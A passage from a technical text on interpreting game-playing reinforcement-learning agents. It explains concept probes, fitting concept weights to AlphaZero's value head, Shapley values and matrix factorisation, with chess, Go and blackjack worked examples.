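Compared with the three conditions of Das and colleagues, this approach replaces an expert's opinion about the goal with a calculation from the agent's values. The two can disagree, because DRS will keep any concept that separates the right states. Many of the candidates in the experiments are thresholds such as "the paddle's height is above 0", which resemble "knight on a4" more than "king safety". The calculation also applies to the set of concepts as a whole. If two concepts always occur together, dropping either one merges no states, so neither seems to matter even though the agent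 may need one of them. DRS can also choose only from the candidates it receives. If the error stays high with every candidate included, the list is too short. The method of Sreedharan and colleagues detects the same problem when no possible preconditions remain on its list.

The condition is useful for explaining values because it compares action values rather than only state values. The two earlier chess positions worth +0.5 have different best moves, so their action values differ and the concepts must distinguish them. Raman and colleagues did not test board games, and their method would need changes for chess because its distance measure compares the same action in two states, and two chess positions rarely allow the same set of moves.

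## Testing whether the network represents a concept

A rule can establish that White's king is unsafe in a position, but the agent's network may not compute king safety. If it doesn't, king safety can't be part of the reason for the value the network outputs. Researchers use probes to look for concepts inside a network. A probe is a small model trained to predict a concept from the network's activations, the numbers that its inner layers compute for a given position.

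### How a probe works

To probe a chess network for mobility, a researcher would:

1. calculate the mobility score of many positions with a rule
2. run the network on the same positions and record the activations at each layer
3. fit a probe to one layer's activations on some of the positions, leaving the network unchanged
4. score the probe on the remaining positions
5. repeat the test on the raw board, on an untrained network and with random labels, for comparison

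Most probes are linear. If $\mathbf{z}$ stands for a layer's activations, the probe is

$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{z} + b \;\;\text{(numerical concepts)} \qquad g(\mathbf{z}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{z} + b) \;\;\text{(yes-or-no concepts)}$$

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant $b$. For a yes-or-no concept, the function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns this sum into a number between 0 and 1, and the probe classifies the concept as present if the number is above 0.5. The weights $\mathbf{w}$ form a concept vector, and moving the activations in its direction increases the probe's estimate of the concept.

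Thomas McGrath and colleagues, who probed AlphaZero in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, chose the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(g(\mathbf{z}_n) - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1 + |b|\right)$$

where $c_n$ is the value of the concept in position $n$. The first term is the average squared error. The second, whose strength $\lambda$ they set on separate positions, penalises large weights and makes most of them exactly zero, so the probe is sparse. Each layer in this study has $8 \times 8 \times 256 = 16{,}384$ activations, and a probe that could use all of them freely might fit accidental patterns in the data.

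The score for a numerical concept is

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m \left(c_m - g(\mathbf{z}_m)\right)^2}{\sum_m \left(c_m - \bar{c}\right)^2}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the concept's mean over the test positions. Suppose four positions have mobility scores of −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the probe predicts −0.5, 0, 1 and 1.5. Its squared errors add up to 0.5, while guessing the mean every time would give 5, so $r^2 = 0.9$. The activations, read linearly, account for 90% of the variation in mobility. This doesn't mean that mobility accounts for 90% of the agent's value, which plays no part in the calculation. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues rescale the accuracy so that coin-flipping scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. An accuracy of 90% becomes 0.8.

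A high score can mean that the network has made information about the position easier to read, but not that it has added any, because the input already contains everything about the position. For example, a rook gives check only if nothing stands between it and the king, and no weighted sum over the pieces on individual squares can determine that. If a linear probe can read "in check" from a later layer, the earlier layers have done most of the computation needed to detect it.

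The comparisons help show why a probe scores well. If a probe does equally well on the raw board, the concept was already easy to read from the board. An untrained network also turns the board into thousands of new numbers, some of which may help a probe by luck, so only an improvement over the untrained network can come from training. Nothing on the board predicts random labels, so a good score on the test set would point to a mistake in the procedure, such as the same positions appearing in both the training and test sets.

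Repeating the random-label test shows how high a score can get by chance. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), which studied a language model trained by reinforcement learning, shuffled the labels 999 times for each comparison. The score was the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random example with the property above a random one without it. Shuffled labels gave an average AUC of 0.50, as expected, but the highest was 0.61. In this set-up, an AUC of 0.6 on the real labels would have been weak evidence that the network represents the property.

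### What probes found in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned only from self-play, so it can't have acquired human concepts by imitating people. McGrath and colleagues, including the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, released their study of AlphaZero as a preprint in 2021 and published a revised version in *PNAS* in 2022.

The researchers sampled 100,000 human games at random from the ChessBase archive and removed duplicate positions. For each numerical concept, they used 100,000 positions for training, 30,000 for validation and 30,000 for testing. The concepts were the terms of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, such as material, mobility, king safety and threats, along with its total score and 116 concepts they programmed themselves, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks of layers, and the researchers saved copies of it during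 a million training steps. They fitted a separate probe for every combination of concept, block and saved copy, then charted when in training and where in the network each concept became readable.

In many of the charts, the probes score poorly at every depth until about training step 32,000. At later steps, scores rise quickly over the first blocks and level off by about block 10. From step 64,000 onwards, $r^2$ for Stockfish's total score exceeds 0.75 after ten blocks. A second training run produced similar charts.

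The network's design partly explains why scores rise with depth. Each operation combines information only from a square and its immediate neighbours, so information about a bishop in one corner takes several layers to reach the opposite corner. A probe can therefore detect captures by nearby pieces earlier in the network than captures from across the board.

Most concepts become little easier to read from the network after block 10, so McGrath and colleagues suggest that the second half selects moves or computes features that were not on their list. One exception is whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, which becomes easier to read all the way through the network. They take this as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead without any search.

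Stockfish's "threats" term became easier for a linear probe to read at first and then harder as AlphaZero grew stronger. In well-trained networks, the probe's score for this term peaks in an early block and drops sharply in later ones. The terms for material and imbalance (a bonus for certain combinations of pieces) show a similar drop. The later layers may use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. AlphaZero may also judge threats differently, since Stockfish's term combines the threats on the board with its programmers' opinion of how much each is worth. More specific concepts, such as whether the player can capture the opponent's queen, stayed easy to read. It therefore seems more likely that AlphaZero increasingly disagreed with Stockfish's formula than that it lost the underlying idea, although the probes can't show which is right.

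Other concepts scored poorly throughout, particularly those about pawns. The probe's sparsity may partly explain this, since a side can have up to eight pawns and a probe with few non-zero weights can't cover them all. Even the difference in material between the two players, which is simple arithmetic on the raw board, became readable only after training. The researchers think this is because the probe can use only a small part of the input. A score near zero is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent a concept.

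### When the probe disagrees with Stockfish

McGrath and colleagues also examined the 0.05% of test positions where their probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. In 12 of these positions, the probe rated White higher than Stockfish did. White could capture Black's queen in all 12, often halfway through an exchange of queens.

Suppose Black has just captured White's queen with its own, and White can recapture. Stockfish's evaluation function counts White as a queen down. This doesn't hurt Stockfish's play, because its search continues through exchanges before relying on the evaluation. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of the exchange and use the network's value for that position, so that value needs to account for the recapture. The researchers think that the activations contain information about the recapture, and that this shifted the probe's estimate in White's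 favour.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests on 12 positions and nobody tested it directly. In its favour, this was the first combination of concept, block and training step that the researchers tried, and they did not adjust the cutoff. The example also shows that a probe's errors can be informative. Here, the label described the position poorly, and the network may have computed something better.

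### Smaller boards and another engine

In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) trained agents on boards of 4×5 and 6×6 squares, because few research groups can afford to train an AlphaZero. They probed for material advantage, a threat of checkmate, a threat to the opponent's queen, and check. No database of human games exists for such boards, so they generated positions by having saved versions of their agents play each other, with some randomness in the choice of moves. For each concept, they collected 250,000 positions with it and 250,000 without.

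In the 4×5 agent, a sparse linear probe could detect material advantage first, then the threat to the queen after about 30 rounds of training and the mate threat after about 50. Check remained hard to detect throughout. The agent still drew almost all its games, which is the correct result on this board if both sides play perfectly, so an agent can apparently play very well without representing check in a form that such a probe can find.

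In the 6×6 agent, probes could detect material advantage and the mate threat before any training. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's larger size and its skip connections, which carry a layer's input forward to later layers. Someone who probed only the trained network might have concluded that it learned both concepts by playing.

Pálsson and Björnsson studied Stockfish 14.1 in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023). This engine could evaluate positions with either its old hand-written function or a small neural network called NNUE, so they could test how well the network represents concepts that programmers had written for the same engine. They used 100,000 positions and compared the network's input with its first hidden layer, using ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks the weights without setting them to zero.

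Every concept was easier to read from the hidden layer. The score more than quadrupled for "winnable", a term that lowers the evaluation in endgames that are hard to win, but hardly changed for "space". The study did not include an untrained network, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from training.

King safety and threats scored poorly, particularly in the middle stages of the game. To find out why, Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the network and the hand-written function disagreed about which side had a clear advantage. The network was better at judging forks, mating attacks and pawns close to promotion. The hand-written function often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately. The network evidently has some way of assessing attacks on the king, but it doesn't match the formula named "king safety", so an explanation based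 only on the low score would wrongly omit those attacks.

McGrath and colleagues connected AlphaZero's apparent look-ahead with the network's training to predict moves. But NNUE, which learns only to evaluate positions, can also detect threats that take several moves to carry out, so this ability doesn't seem to require training to predict moves.

### Labels from Go commentary

Engine formulas are precise but may differ from what players mean by a term. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Nicholas Tomlin, Andre He and Dan Klein instead used the Go terms in reviewers' comments as labels. They probed two networks that choose moves. One was trained on 228,000 games to imitate human players, and the other, ELF OpenGo, was trained by reinforcement learning in the style of AlphaGo Zero. The scores below are AUCs (0.5 is chance) from each network's best layer.

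| Label | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| "Pincer" (attack on a corner approach) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| "Ko" (repetitive capture sequence) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| "Atari" (threat to capture) | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| "Cut" (separating two groups) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| "Force" (requiring a response) | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Average for terms in comments | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Average for patterns found by rules | 0.96 | 0.98 |

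The Go terms were significantly easier to predict than 60 ordinary control words. They were also easier to predict from the imitation network than from an untrained network of the same design. Their scores were still far below those for rule-based patterns, mainly because the labels are noisy. Reviewers often don't mention an obvious atari, so a probe that correctly detects it counts as wrong.

Patterns were easiest to read from early layers and comment terms from late ones. Tomlin and colleagues conclude that players' words correspond to more abstract features of the network. Another possible reason is that reviewers tend to mention an atari when it matters for the next move, and the late layers are closest to the choice of a move. The probe may be detecting that the atari is important, which would be useful for an explanation but isn't quite the same as detecting the atari.

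### Matching single neurons with combinations of concepts

Researchers use a probe to look for a chosen concept across a whole layer. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) instead explains individual neurons, by finding the combination of concepts that best describes when each neuron is active. Jiang, Huang and Zuo tested this method on networks trained on blackjack and Lunar Lander, including networks that output action values.

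For blackjack, the basic concepts are the player's total, the dealer's visible card and whether the player has an ace that can count as 11. The method joins them with "and", "or" and "not". It counts a neuron as active when its activation is above 0, and measures the match by the Jaccard similarity:

$$J = \frac{\text{states where the neuron is active and the concept holds}}{\text{states where at least one of these is true}}$$

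If a neuron is active in 100 states, a concept holds in 90, and both are true in 80, then $J = 80/110 \approx 0.73$. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the search extends only the ten best at each step, up to a length of five.

In the blackjack network, one neuron matched "the player's total is between 17 and 21" with a similarity of 0.92. Its output weights are 0.371 for sticking and 0.157 for taking another card. With a total of 20 against a dealer's 9, its activation was 2.044, so it added about 0.76 to the value of sticking and 0.32 to the value of taking another card. This links the concept to action values more directly than a probe does, because researchers can calculate the neuron's contribution from its activation and weights.

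However, a high similarity can be misleading. If a neuron is active in 90% of states, a concept that is always true matches it with a similarity of 0.9. Another blackjack neuron matched "the total is not 9, 10 or 11" with a similarity of 0.89, but that description fits most hands, so the score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the neuron is active.

Jiang and colleagues checked their descriptions of neurons by changing the state. When they lowered the player's total from 20 to 14, the neuron for high totals switched off and the agent took a card instead of sticking. This confirms that the neuron responds to the total, but not that it changed the decision, because the new input also affected the other neurons.

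### Choices that change the score

The choice of positions can change a probe's score even when the network stays the same. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) probed a network that plays at grandmaster level without search, using positions that experts had labelled with six concepts, such as knight outposts and control of the centre. Probes trained on standard chess recognised knight outposts with 83.6% accuracy in standard positions but 72.4% in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. For control of the centre, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 72.9%.

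Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. Their results don't rule out a simpler explanation, that the probes learned features typical of standard positions. New probes trained only on Chess960 positions might have distinguished between these explanations, and they also did worse than the standard probes, scoring 72.5% for outposts. But each concept had only 40 Chess960 positions, and probes trained on so few examples could do badly on any network. Under either explanation, a probe's score on standard chess doesn't necessarily apply to unusual positions.

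Researchers who compare networks can at least test them on the same positions. McGrath and colleagues used one set of human games for every stage of AlphaZero's training, so changes in probe scores had to come from the network. But a self-taught agent may have concepts for positions that people rarely reach, and human games could miss these. *Playing Dumb* (2026) also kept the positions and labels fixed when probing Maia-2, a network that imitates chess players of different strengths. The probes read 172 concepts about equally well whether the network was imitating a player rated below 1100 or one rated 2000 or more. The concepts seem to remain available even when the network imitates weaker players, who presumably use them less.

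Class balance matters for yes-or-no concepts because many of them are rare. If 2% of positions contain a mate threat, a probe that always outputs "no" is 98% accurate. McGrath and colleagues therefore used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, as did Hammersborg and Strümke. The resulting score does not show how often the probe's detections would be right during a game. Suppose a probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of position. In 1,000 ordinary positions, it would detect 18 of the 20 mate threats but also raise 98 false alarms, so only about 16% of its detections would be right. A system that explained values by listing whatever its probes detected would mention many threats that don't exist.

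It is harder to decide how powerful the probe should be. A powerful probe may compute the concept from a description of the board, and its score would then reflect the probe's abilities more than the network's. A weak probe may miss a concept that the network does represent. McGrath and colleagues imagine a set of activations, one for each square, that marks any queen under attack. A sparse probe may keep weights only for the squares where queens are most often attacked, and overlook the rest.

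Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) showed in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* that a linear probe can be bad at detecting information that a network contains. They trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the position from them. The reconstruction was almost perfect, so the 32 numbers had to encode whether White has a queen. Yet as training went on, a linear probe became worse at detecting the queen from those numbers, while a small neural network probe could still detect it.

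Stronger probes need more data, though. Pálsson and Björnsson had a million positions. Lomasov and colleagues had far fewer, and their neural probe was the least accurate of three types, at 62.3% for knight outposts in standard chess compared with 83.6% for a sparse linear probe.

The same experiments by Pálsson and Björnsson give a reason not to rank concepts' importance by their probe scores. When they retrained Stockfish's network without positions in which only one side has a pair of bishops, the engine lost about 22 rating points. It lost only 10 when they instead left out positions in which only one side has a pair of knights, although probes had detected the two concepts almost equally well in the original network. Subtracting an untrained network's probe scores did not make the scores a better guide to importance.

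Testing on new positions doesn't protect against correlated concepts, because the correlation usually holds there too. In the Go study, the ordinary word "opponents" had AUCs of 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most of the Go terms. Playing Go doesn't require a concept of the word "opponents", so the probe presumably detected something that tends to occur in the same comments. The Go term "fuseki", meaning the opening, scored about as well, and a probe might predict it simply from the small number of stones on the board.

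One remedy is to compare only positions that share the suspected cause, for instance by testing "fuseki" on boards with similar numbers of stones. This isn't always possible. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its king from an attacking piece. Moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check, which would change a second concept. If a probe detects one concept through another, an explanation based on the probe may name the wrong concept.

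## Breaking a value estimate into concept contributions

A probe can show that a chess network's activations carry information about king safety, but not how much an unsafe king lowers the network's value estimate. A hand-written evaluation function includes that amount as an explicit term. Researchers can approximate such terms for a learned value head by finding the weighted sum of concepts that best predicts its output.

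### Predicting AlphaZero's values from concepts

McGrath and colleagues tried this in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. They computed concepts for positions from human games, recorded the network's value $v$ for each position, and predicted that value with the formula

$$\hat{v} = \tanh\left(w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_Jc_J + b\right)$$

where the $c_j$ are the concept values, the $w_j$ are their weights and $b$ is a constant. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and AlphaZero's value head also ends with it. Unlike a probe, this formula makes no use of the activations.

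The best weights are those with the smallest average error over $N = 100{,}000$ positions:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\hat{v}_n - v_n\right|$$

The researchers kept another 30,000 positions for testing. They used the absolute error because the squared error consistently gave piece weights that were too low. They also fitted new weights to each saved copy of the network to track how the weights changed during training.

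The concepts in the first set were the differences between the players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The analysis of this set included only positions in which at least one of these numbers differed. After about 128,000 training steps, the weights settled near the values that chess players commonly use. In the version that beginners learn, a knight or bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine.

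The preprint shows the piece weights only in a chart, but *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) gives numbers from a similar calculation. It estimates a knight at 3.05 pawns, a bishop at 3.33, a rook at 5.63 and a queen at 9.5. These figures come from predicting the results of games AlphaZero played with search, so they don't describe the value head itself. The estimates were quite different in several chess variants that give pawns more ways to move, which suggests that the calculation reflects something about the game being played, beyond the conventional piece values.

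The second set of concepts consisted of six terms from Stockfish 8's evaluation: material, imbalance, king safety, mobility, space and threats. McGrath and colleagues divided each term by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies between positions. Each weight therefore gives the effect of a typical difference in the concept, so the weights can be compared.

### How the weights change during training

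The preprint and the published version describe the timing somewhat differently:

| Concept | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Contributes from 16,000 steps | Significant at 2,000 steps |
| King safety, threats, mobility | Contribute from 32,000 steps | Significant only after 8,000 steps, with a large rise from 32,000 |
| Space | Low weight, appears late | Significant at 2,000 steps |
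| Imbalance | Small negative weight | Minimal weight at 32,000 steps, then about zero |

The published version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* uses three training runs and tests whether each weight differs from zero. A very small weight can pass this test, which may be why space appears early in one version and late in the other. In both versions, material dominates the early values, and king safety and mobility become important later.

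Vladimir Kramnik's impressions of the games fit this order. Before he saw the other results, he compared games between saved copies of AlphaZero. He thought the copy from step 16,000 had a crude understanding of material and lost games through bad exchanges, while the copy from step 32,000 had a solid grasp of it. Between steps 32,000 and 64,000, he saw the main improvement in king safety. The copies played with search, so his impressions only indirectly support a claim about the value head.

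An untrained network may give nearly every position a value close to zero, in which case all the weights will tend to grow as its values spread out during training. A weight's growth relative to the others is therefore better evidence that the concept has become more important in the network's evaluations. The published version allows for this by dividing each piece weight by the weight of a pawn.

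More seriously, the preprint gives no figure for how closely either formula matches the network's values. Its $r^2$ scores are for the probes, which predict concepts rather than the value. The weights therefore show the relative importance of the six concepts, but not whether together they account for nearly all of AlphaZero's value estimates or only a small part.

### A worked position

Suppose a researcher has fitted the formula with three concepts and a constant of zero. It is White's move, and White has more material and mobility but an unsafe king. The concept values are in standard deviations, so +1 for material doesn't mean one extra pawn.

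| Concept | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | +1 | 0.30 | +0.30 |
| Mobility | +0.5 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| King safety | −1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Sum | | | +0.15 |

The predicted value is $\tanh(0.15) \approx 0.15$, but suppose the network's value is 0.40. To compare the two on the scale where the contributions add up, the researcher reverses the tanh:

$$\tanh^{-1}(0.40) = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1 + 0.40}{1 - 0.40} \approx 0.42$$

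The concepts account for 0.15 of this, which leaves a residual of 0.27. About 65% of the network's judgement is unexplained.

The scale before tanh is better for this purpose because a contribution has the same size there regardless of the other terms. Adding 0.30 before tanh raises a final value of 0 to 0.29, but raises a final value of 0.91 only to 0.95. In a game without draws, the value before tanh is half the logarithm of the odds of winning, so a contribution of +0.30 always multiplies those odds by $e^{0.6} \approx 1.8$.

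The explanation should give the residual as a number alongside the other terms. A percentage alone can mislead, because positive and negative terms cancel. If the network's value were 0.01, the residual would be −0.14, which is 14 times the size of the value, even though the concepts' prediction would be off by less than before (0.14 instead of 0.27). For the position above, the explanation might be: "White's material (+0.30) and mobility (+0.10) outweigh its unsafe king (−0.25), but most of White's advantage (+0.27 of +0.42) comes from something these concepts don't cover." Without the last part, a reader would probably assume that the three concepts explain White's whole advantage.

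### The contribution of a move

A move's contribution through a concept is the change in that concept's term, $w_j(c_j' - c_j)$, where $c_j'$ is the concept's value after the move. Suppose White gives back some material to bring its king to safety, and the network's value for White rises from 0.40 to 0.50:

| Term | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | +0.30 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Mobility | +0.10 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
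| King safety | −0.25 | 0.00 | +0.25 |
| Residual | +0.27 | +0.25 | −0.02 |
| Network's value before tanh | +0.42 | +0.55 | +0.13 |

The concepts explain the change in value from this move much better than they explain the value of either position. The residual, which is the part of the value the formula misses, hardly changes with the move, so it nearly cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other. The improvement comes from king safety and is partly offset by a loss of material. For another move, the residual might account for most of the change, and anyone presenting the explanation should then say that the concepts don't show why the move is good.

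AlphaZero's network evaluates each position from the point of view of the side to move, so comparing the positions before and after White's move requires reversing the signs of the later value and concepts. This reversal also means that the constant $b$ is added to White's value before the move and subtracted afterwards, which adds $-2b$ to the change if $b$ isn't zero. Comparing the positions after two alternative moves avoids this, because Black is to move in both. It is also more useful, because it shows why White should prefer one move to the other.

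### Where the weighted sum goes wrong

Correlated concepts make the weights unstable. Suppose material and threats had the same value in every position used for fitting. Weights of 0.3 for material and 0.1 for threats would then give the same predictions as 0.1 and 0.3. In a new position with material at +1 and threats at −1, the first pair of weights gives a sum of +0.2 and the second gives −0.2. Real concepts are less strongly correlated, but a small change in the data can still shift weight from one to the other.

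The near-zero weight on Stockfish's imbalance term could come from its correlation with material, since both depend on which pieces are on the board. McGrath and colleagues have some evidence that imbalance instead plays no direct part in the evaluation, because they could not recover it with probes from the last layer before the value head. Repeating the training three times shows whether the weights vary between networks, but it doesn't separate the concepts, because every copy was tested on human games with the same correlations.

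Leaving a concept out has a similar effect. If a formula contains only piece counts, its weight on bishops will include the value of the mobility that bishops usually bring, so that weight is likely to change once mobility has its own term.

A weighted sum also misses interactions between concepts. In the worked position, the formula subtracts the same 0.25 for the unsafe king whether or not the queens are on the board. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, provide evidence of how much such context matters. They defined a piece's value as the change in the evaluation when the piece is removed:

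$$v_x = E(P) - E(P \setminus x)$$

Here $E(P)$ is Stockfish 17's evaluation of position $P$, and $P \setminus x$ is the same position without piece $x$. About 12 million of these values were calculated from grandmasters' games, and networks were trained to predict them. With only the piece's type, colour and square as input, the best network was wrong by an average of 0.78 pawns. Adding a summary of the whole board reduced the average error to 0.65 pawns.

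In one pair of positions with a Black bishop on g7, the network with the board summary valued the bishop at about 4.5 pawns where White's central pawns blocked it, and at 9.5 where it supported an attack. The networks without the summary gave about 5.4 in both positions. These figures suggest that any fixed weight for a bishop will be far off in some positions. They don't show how strongly pieces interact in a value head alone, because Stockfish's evaluations in this study include search.

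A researcher can add a term for an interaction between concepts, such as king safety multiplied by the number of queens. But six concepts have 15 possible pairs, and each new term is likely to correlate with the concepts it combines, which makes the weights less stable.

A formula with a small average error can still be far off in the position someone wants explained. If it is wrong by 0.05 in 99% of positions and by 0.80 in the rest, its average error is below 0.06. The rare failures may well be the interesting cases, such as a rook sacrifice for a winning attack, where material counts heavily against the player but the network's value is high. The absolute error that McGrath and colleagues minimised also penalises such large errors less than squared error would. The residual for the individual position does at least show the failure.

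Finally, a good fit doesn't show that the network's value depends on the concepts. Stockfish's rules calculate the formula's concept values from the board. If the network ignored mobility but responded to something that usually accompanies it, mobility could still receive a large weight. McGrath and colleagues describe their methods as measuring correlation, and showing causation would require changing the position or the activations.

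### Shapley values

Shapley values are another way to divide a value estimate. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to share the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the participants. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) analyses what they mean when applied to a reinforcement learning agent. Here the participants are the features of a state, such as the agent's coordinates, and the proceeds are the value estimate.

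Let $F$ be the set of all features and $u(C)$ the estimate when only the features in the subset $C$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F| - |C| - 1)!}{|F|!}\left(u(C \cup \{i\}) - u(C)\right)$$

where $|C|$ is the number of features in $C$. The formula is easier to understand as a procedure. Reveal the features one at a time, note how much the estimate changes when feature $i$ appears, and average this change over every possible order.

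Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, justify the formula with four conditions:

- The contributions add up to the difference between the estimate with all features known and the estimate with none known.
- Two features that always have the same effect receive the same contribution.
- A feature that never changes the estimate receives zero.
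- If an estimate is a weighted sum of two others, so are its contributions.

Shapley values are the only division that meets all four. Beechey and colleagues calculate $u(C)$ by averaging the agent's estimates over the states that share the known features, giving more weight to states the agent visits more often.

Their 2023 paper works through a small grid with two features, the coordinates $x$ and $y$. Each step costs 1, reaching the goal earns 10, and there is no discount. Going north is worth 8 from states 1 and 2, in the row where $y = 1$, and 9 from states 3 and 4, which are one step closer to the goal. The four states are equally likely. For state 1, where both coordinates are 1, the averages are:

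| Known features | Possible states | Average value of going north |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8.5 |
| $x = 1$ | 1, 3 | 8.5 |
| $y = 1$ | 1, 2 | 8 |
| Both | 1 | 8 |

With two features there are only two orders, so

$$\phi_y = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(8 - 8.5) + (8 - 8.5)\right] = -0.5 \qquad \phi_x = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(8.5 - 8.5) + (8 - 8)\right] = 0$$

The value of 8 is the average of 8.5 minus 0.5 for being in the row further from the goal.

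Beechey and colleagues use this example to warn against concluding from the −0.5 that the agent needs $y$ to perform well. Going north is the best action in all four states, so an agent that couldn't see $y$ would act the same way and earn just as much. The −0.5 explains the estimate only as a prediction. They propose a separate calculation for performance, which hides features from the agent and measures how its return changes.

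Their second example is a position in tic-tac-toe where the agent must block its opponent. Against a perfect opponent, a perfect agent always draws, so every position it reaches has a value of 0. Every square therefore has a Shapley value of 0, including the two with the opponent's marks that make the block necessary. These Shapley values correctly explain the state value, which never varies, but they don't help a player who wants to know which squares matter. Action values might be more informative here, since failing to block would lose the game.

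### Applying Shapley values to concepts

The features in these examples together make up the whole state. Concepts such as material and king safety don't, because many different positions share the same concept values. One way to adapt the definition would be

$$u(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[v(S) \mid c_j(S) = c_j(s) \text{ for every concept } j \text{ in } C\right]$$

which is the network's average value over positions that match the current position $s$ on the known concepts. Suppose the average over all positions is 0. It is 0.30 for positions with the same material as $s$, −0.10 for those with the same king safety, and 0.05 for those that match on both. The Shapley values are then

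$$\phi_{\text{material}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[0.30 + (0.05 + 0.10)\right] = 0.225 \qquad \phi_{\text{king}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[-0.10 + (0.05 - 0.30)\right] = -0.175$$

The concept contributions add up to 0.05. If the network's value for this particular position is 0.40, a residual of 0.35 remains. The guarantee that the contributions add up applies only to the average value of positions with these concept values, so a concept-based explanation would have to report the residual here too.

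The calculation needs a large collection of positions, and the choice of collection affects the answer. An extra pawn may be worth more than average in a set of endgames and less in a set of openings. Few positions will match exactly on several numerical concepts, so a researcher would have to group similar values or train a model to estimate the averages. Six concepts require 64 averages, and 20 would require over a million unless the researcher used only a sample of the orders.

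In return, the method would account for interactions between concepts, since the averages come from the network's own values rather than a weighted sum. But it would still divide each interaction among the concepts involved, so a reader who saw a negative contribution for king safety couldn't tell how much of it depended on the queens being on the board.

Correlated concepts remain a problem. Beechey and colleagues discuss a function that uses one of two correlated features and ignores the other. Learning the ignored feature's value still changes the function's average output, so that feature receives credit. An alternative calculation fills in the unknown features independently of the known ones, which gives the ignored feature zero credit but may create impossible combinations. This alternative is also hard to apply to chess concepts because the network's input is a board. Someone would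 need to construct a legal position with the same material but a different level of king safety, without changing anything else that affects the value.

Shapley values would be easy to compute for the fitted formula, but they would divide up only the formula's prediction, which accounted for 0.15 of the network's 0.42. Before tanh, each concept's Shapley value is $w_j(c_j - \bar{c}_j)$, its weight multiplied by its difference from the average position. If the average position had a king safety of −0.2, the contribution in the earlier example would be −0.20 instead of −0.25.

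## Discovering concepts in the network's activations

A list of concepts can explain a value only through the concepts someone put on it. If material, king safety and the other listed concepts leave much of an estimate unexplained, the rest may come from a concept that no player has named. AlphaZero's network may well represent such concepts, perhaps in its later blocks, where most of the probes in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* stopped improving. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, also played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 that surprised both him and the commentators.

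Researchers can instead look for recurring patterns in the activations, which doesn't require an expert's list of concepts. The patterns are unlabeled, so researchers then have to interpret them.

### Splitting activations into parts that add up

McGrath and colleagues tried this with non-negative matrix factorisation, an established technique for splitting a table of numbers into a few recurring parts. In a network like AlphaZero's, each row of the table $Z$ can hold the 256 activations that a layer computes for one square of one position. The technique approximates $Z$ by the product of two smaller tables:

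$$\min_{A \ge 0,\; F \ge 0} \lVert Z - AF \rVert^2$$

Each of the $k$ rows of $F$ is a factor, meaning a pattern of activations, and $A$ gives the amount of each factor on each square. No entry in either table may be negative, so one factor never cancels another. Suppose a layer has three activations per square and the factors are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2). A square with activations (2, 2, 2) contains one unit of each factor, and a square with (4, 2, 0) contains two units of the first. A researcher can map a factor by shading each square according to how much of the factor it contains.

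McGrath and colleagues used the maps to identify factors related to the choice of a move. They present this analysis as a preliminary step towards finding concepts without labels, and it doesn't connect the factors with the value head. They also measured how each neuron's activity varies with the network's inputs, which shows what combination of pieces and squares tends to accompany it.

Matrix factorisation finds patterns that account for much of the activations, whether or not they matter to the game. A factor that marks the location of the pawns may reduce the reconstruction error more than one that marks a decisive weakness. Researchers also have to choose the number of factors, $k$, and too small a value can merge unrelated patterns. The basic method treats each position separately, so it cannot detect a plan that spans several moves.

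### Comparing a preferred line with worse ones

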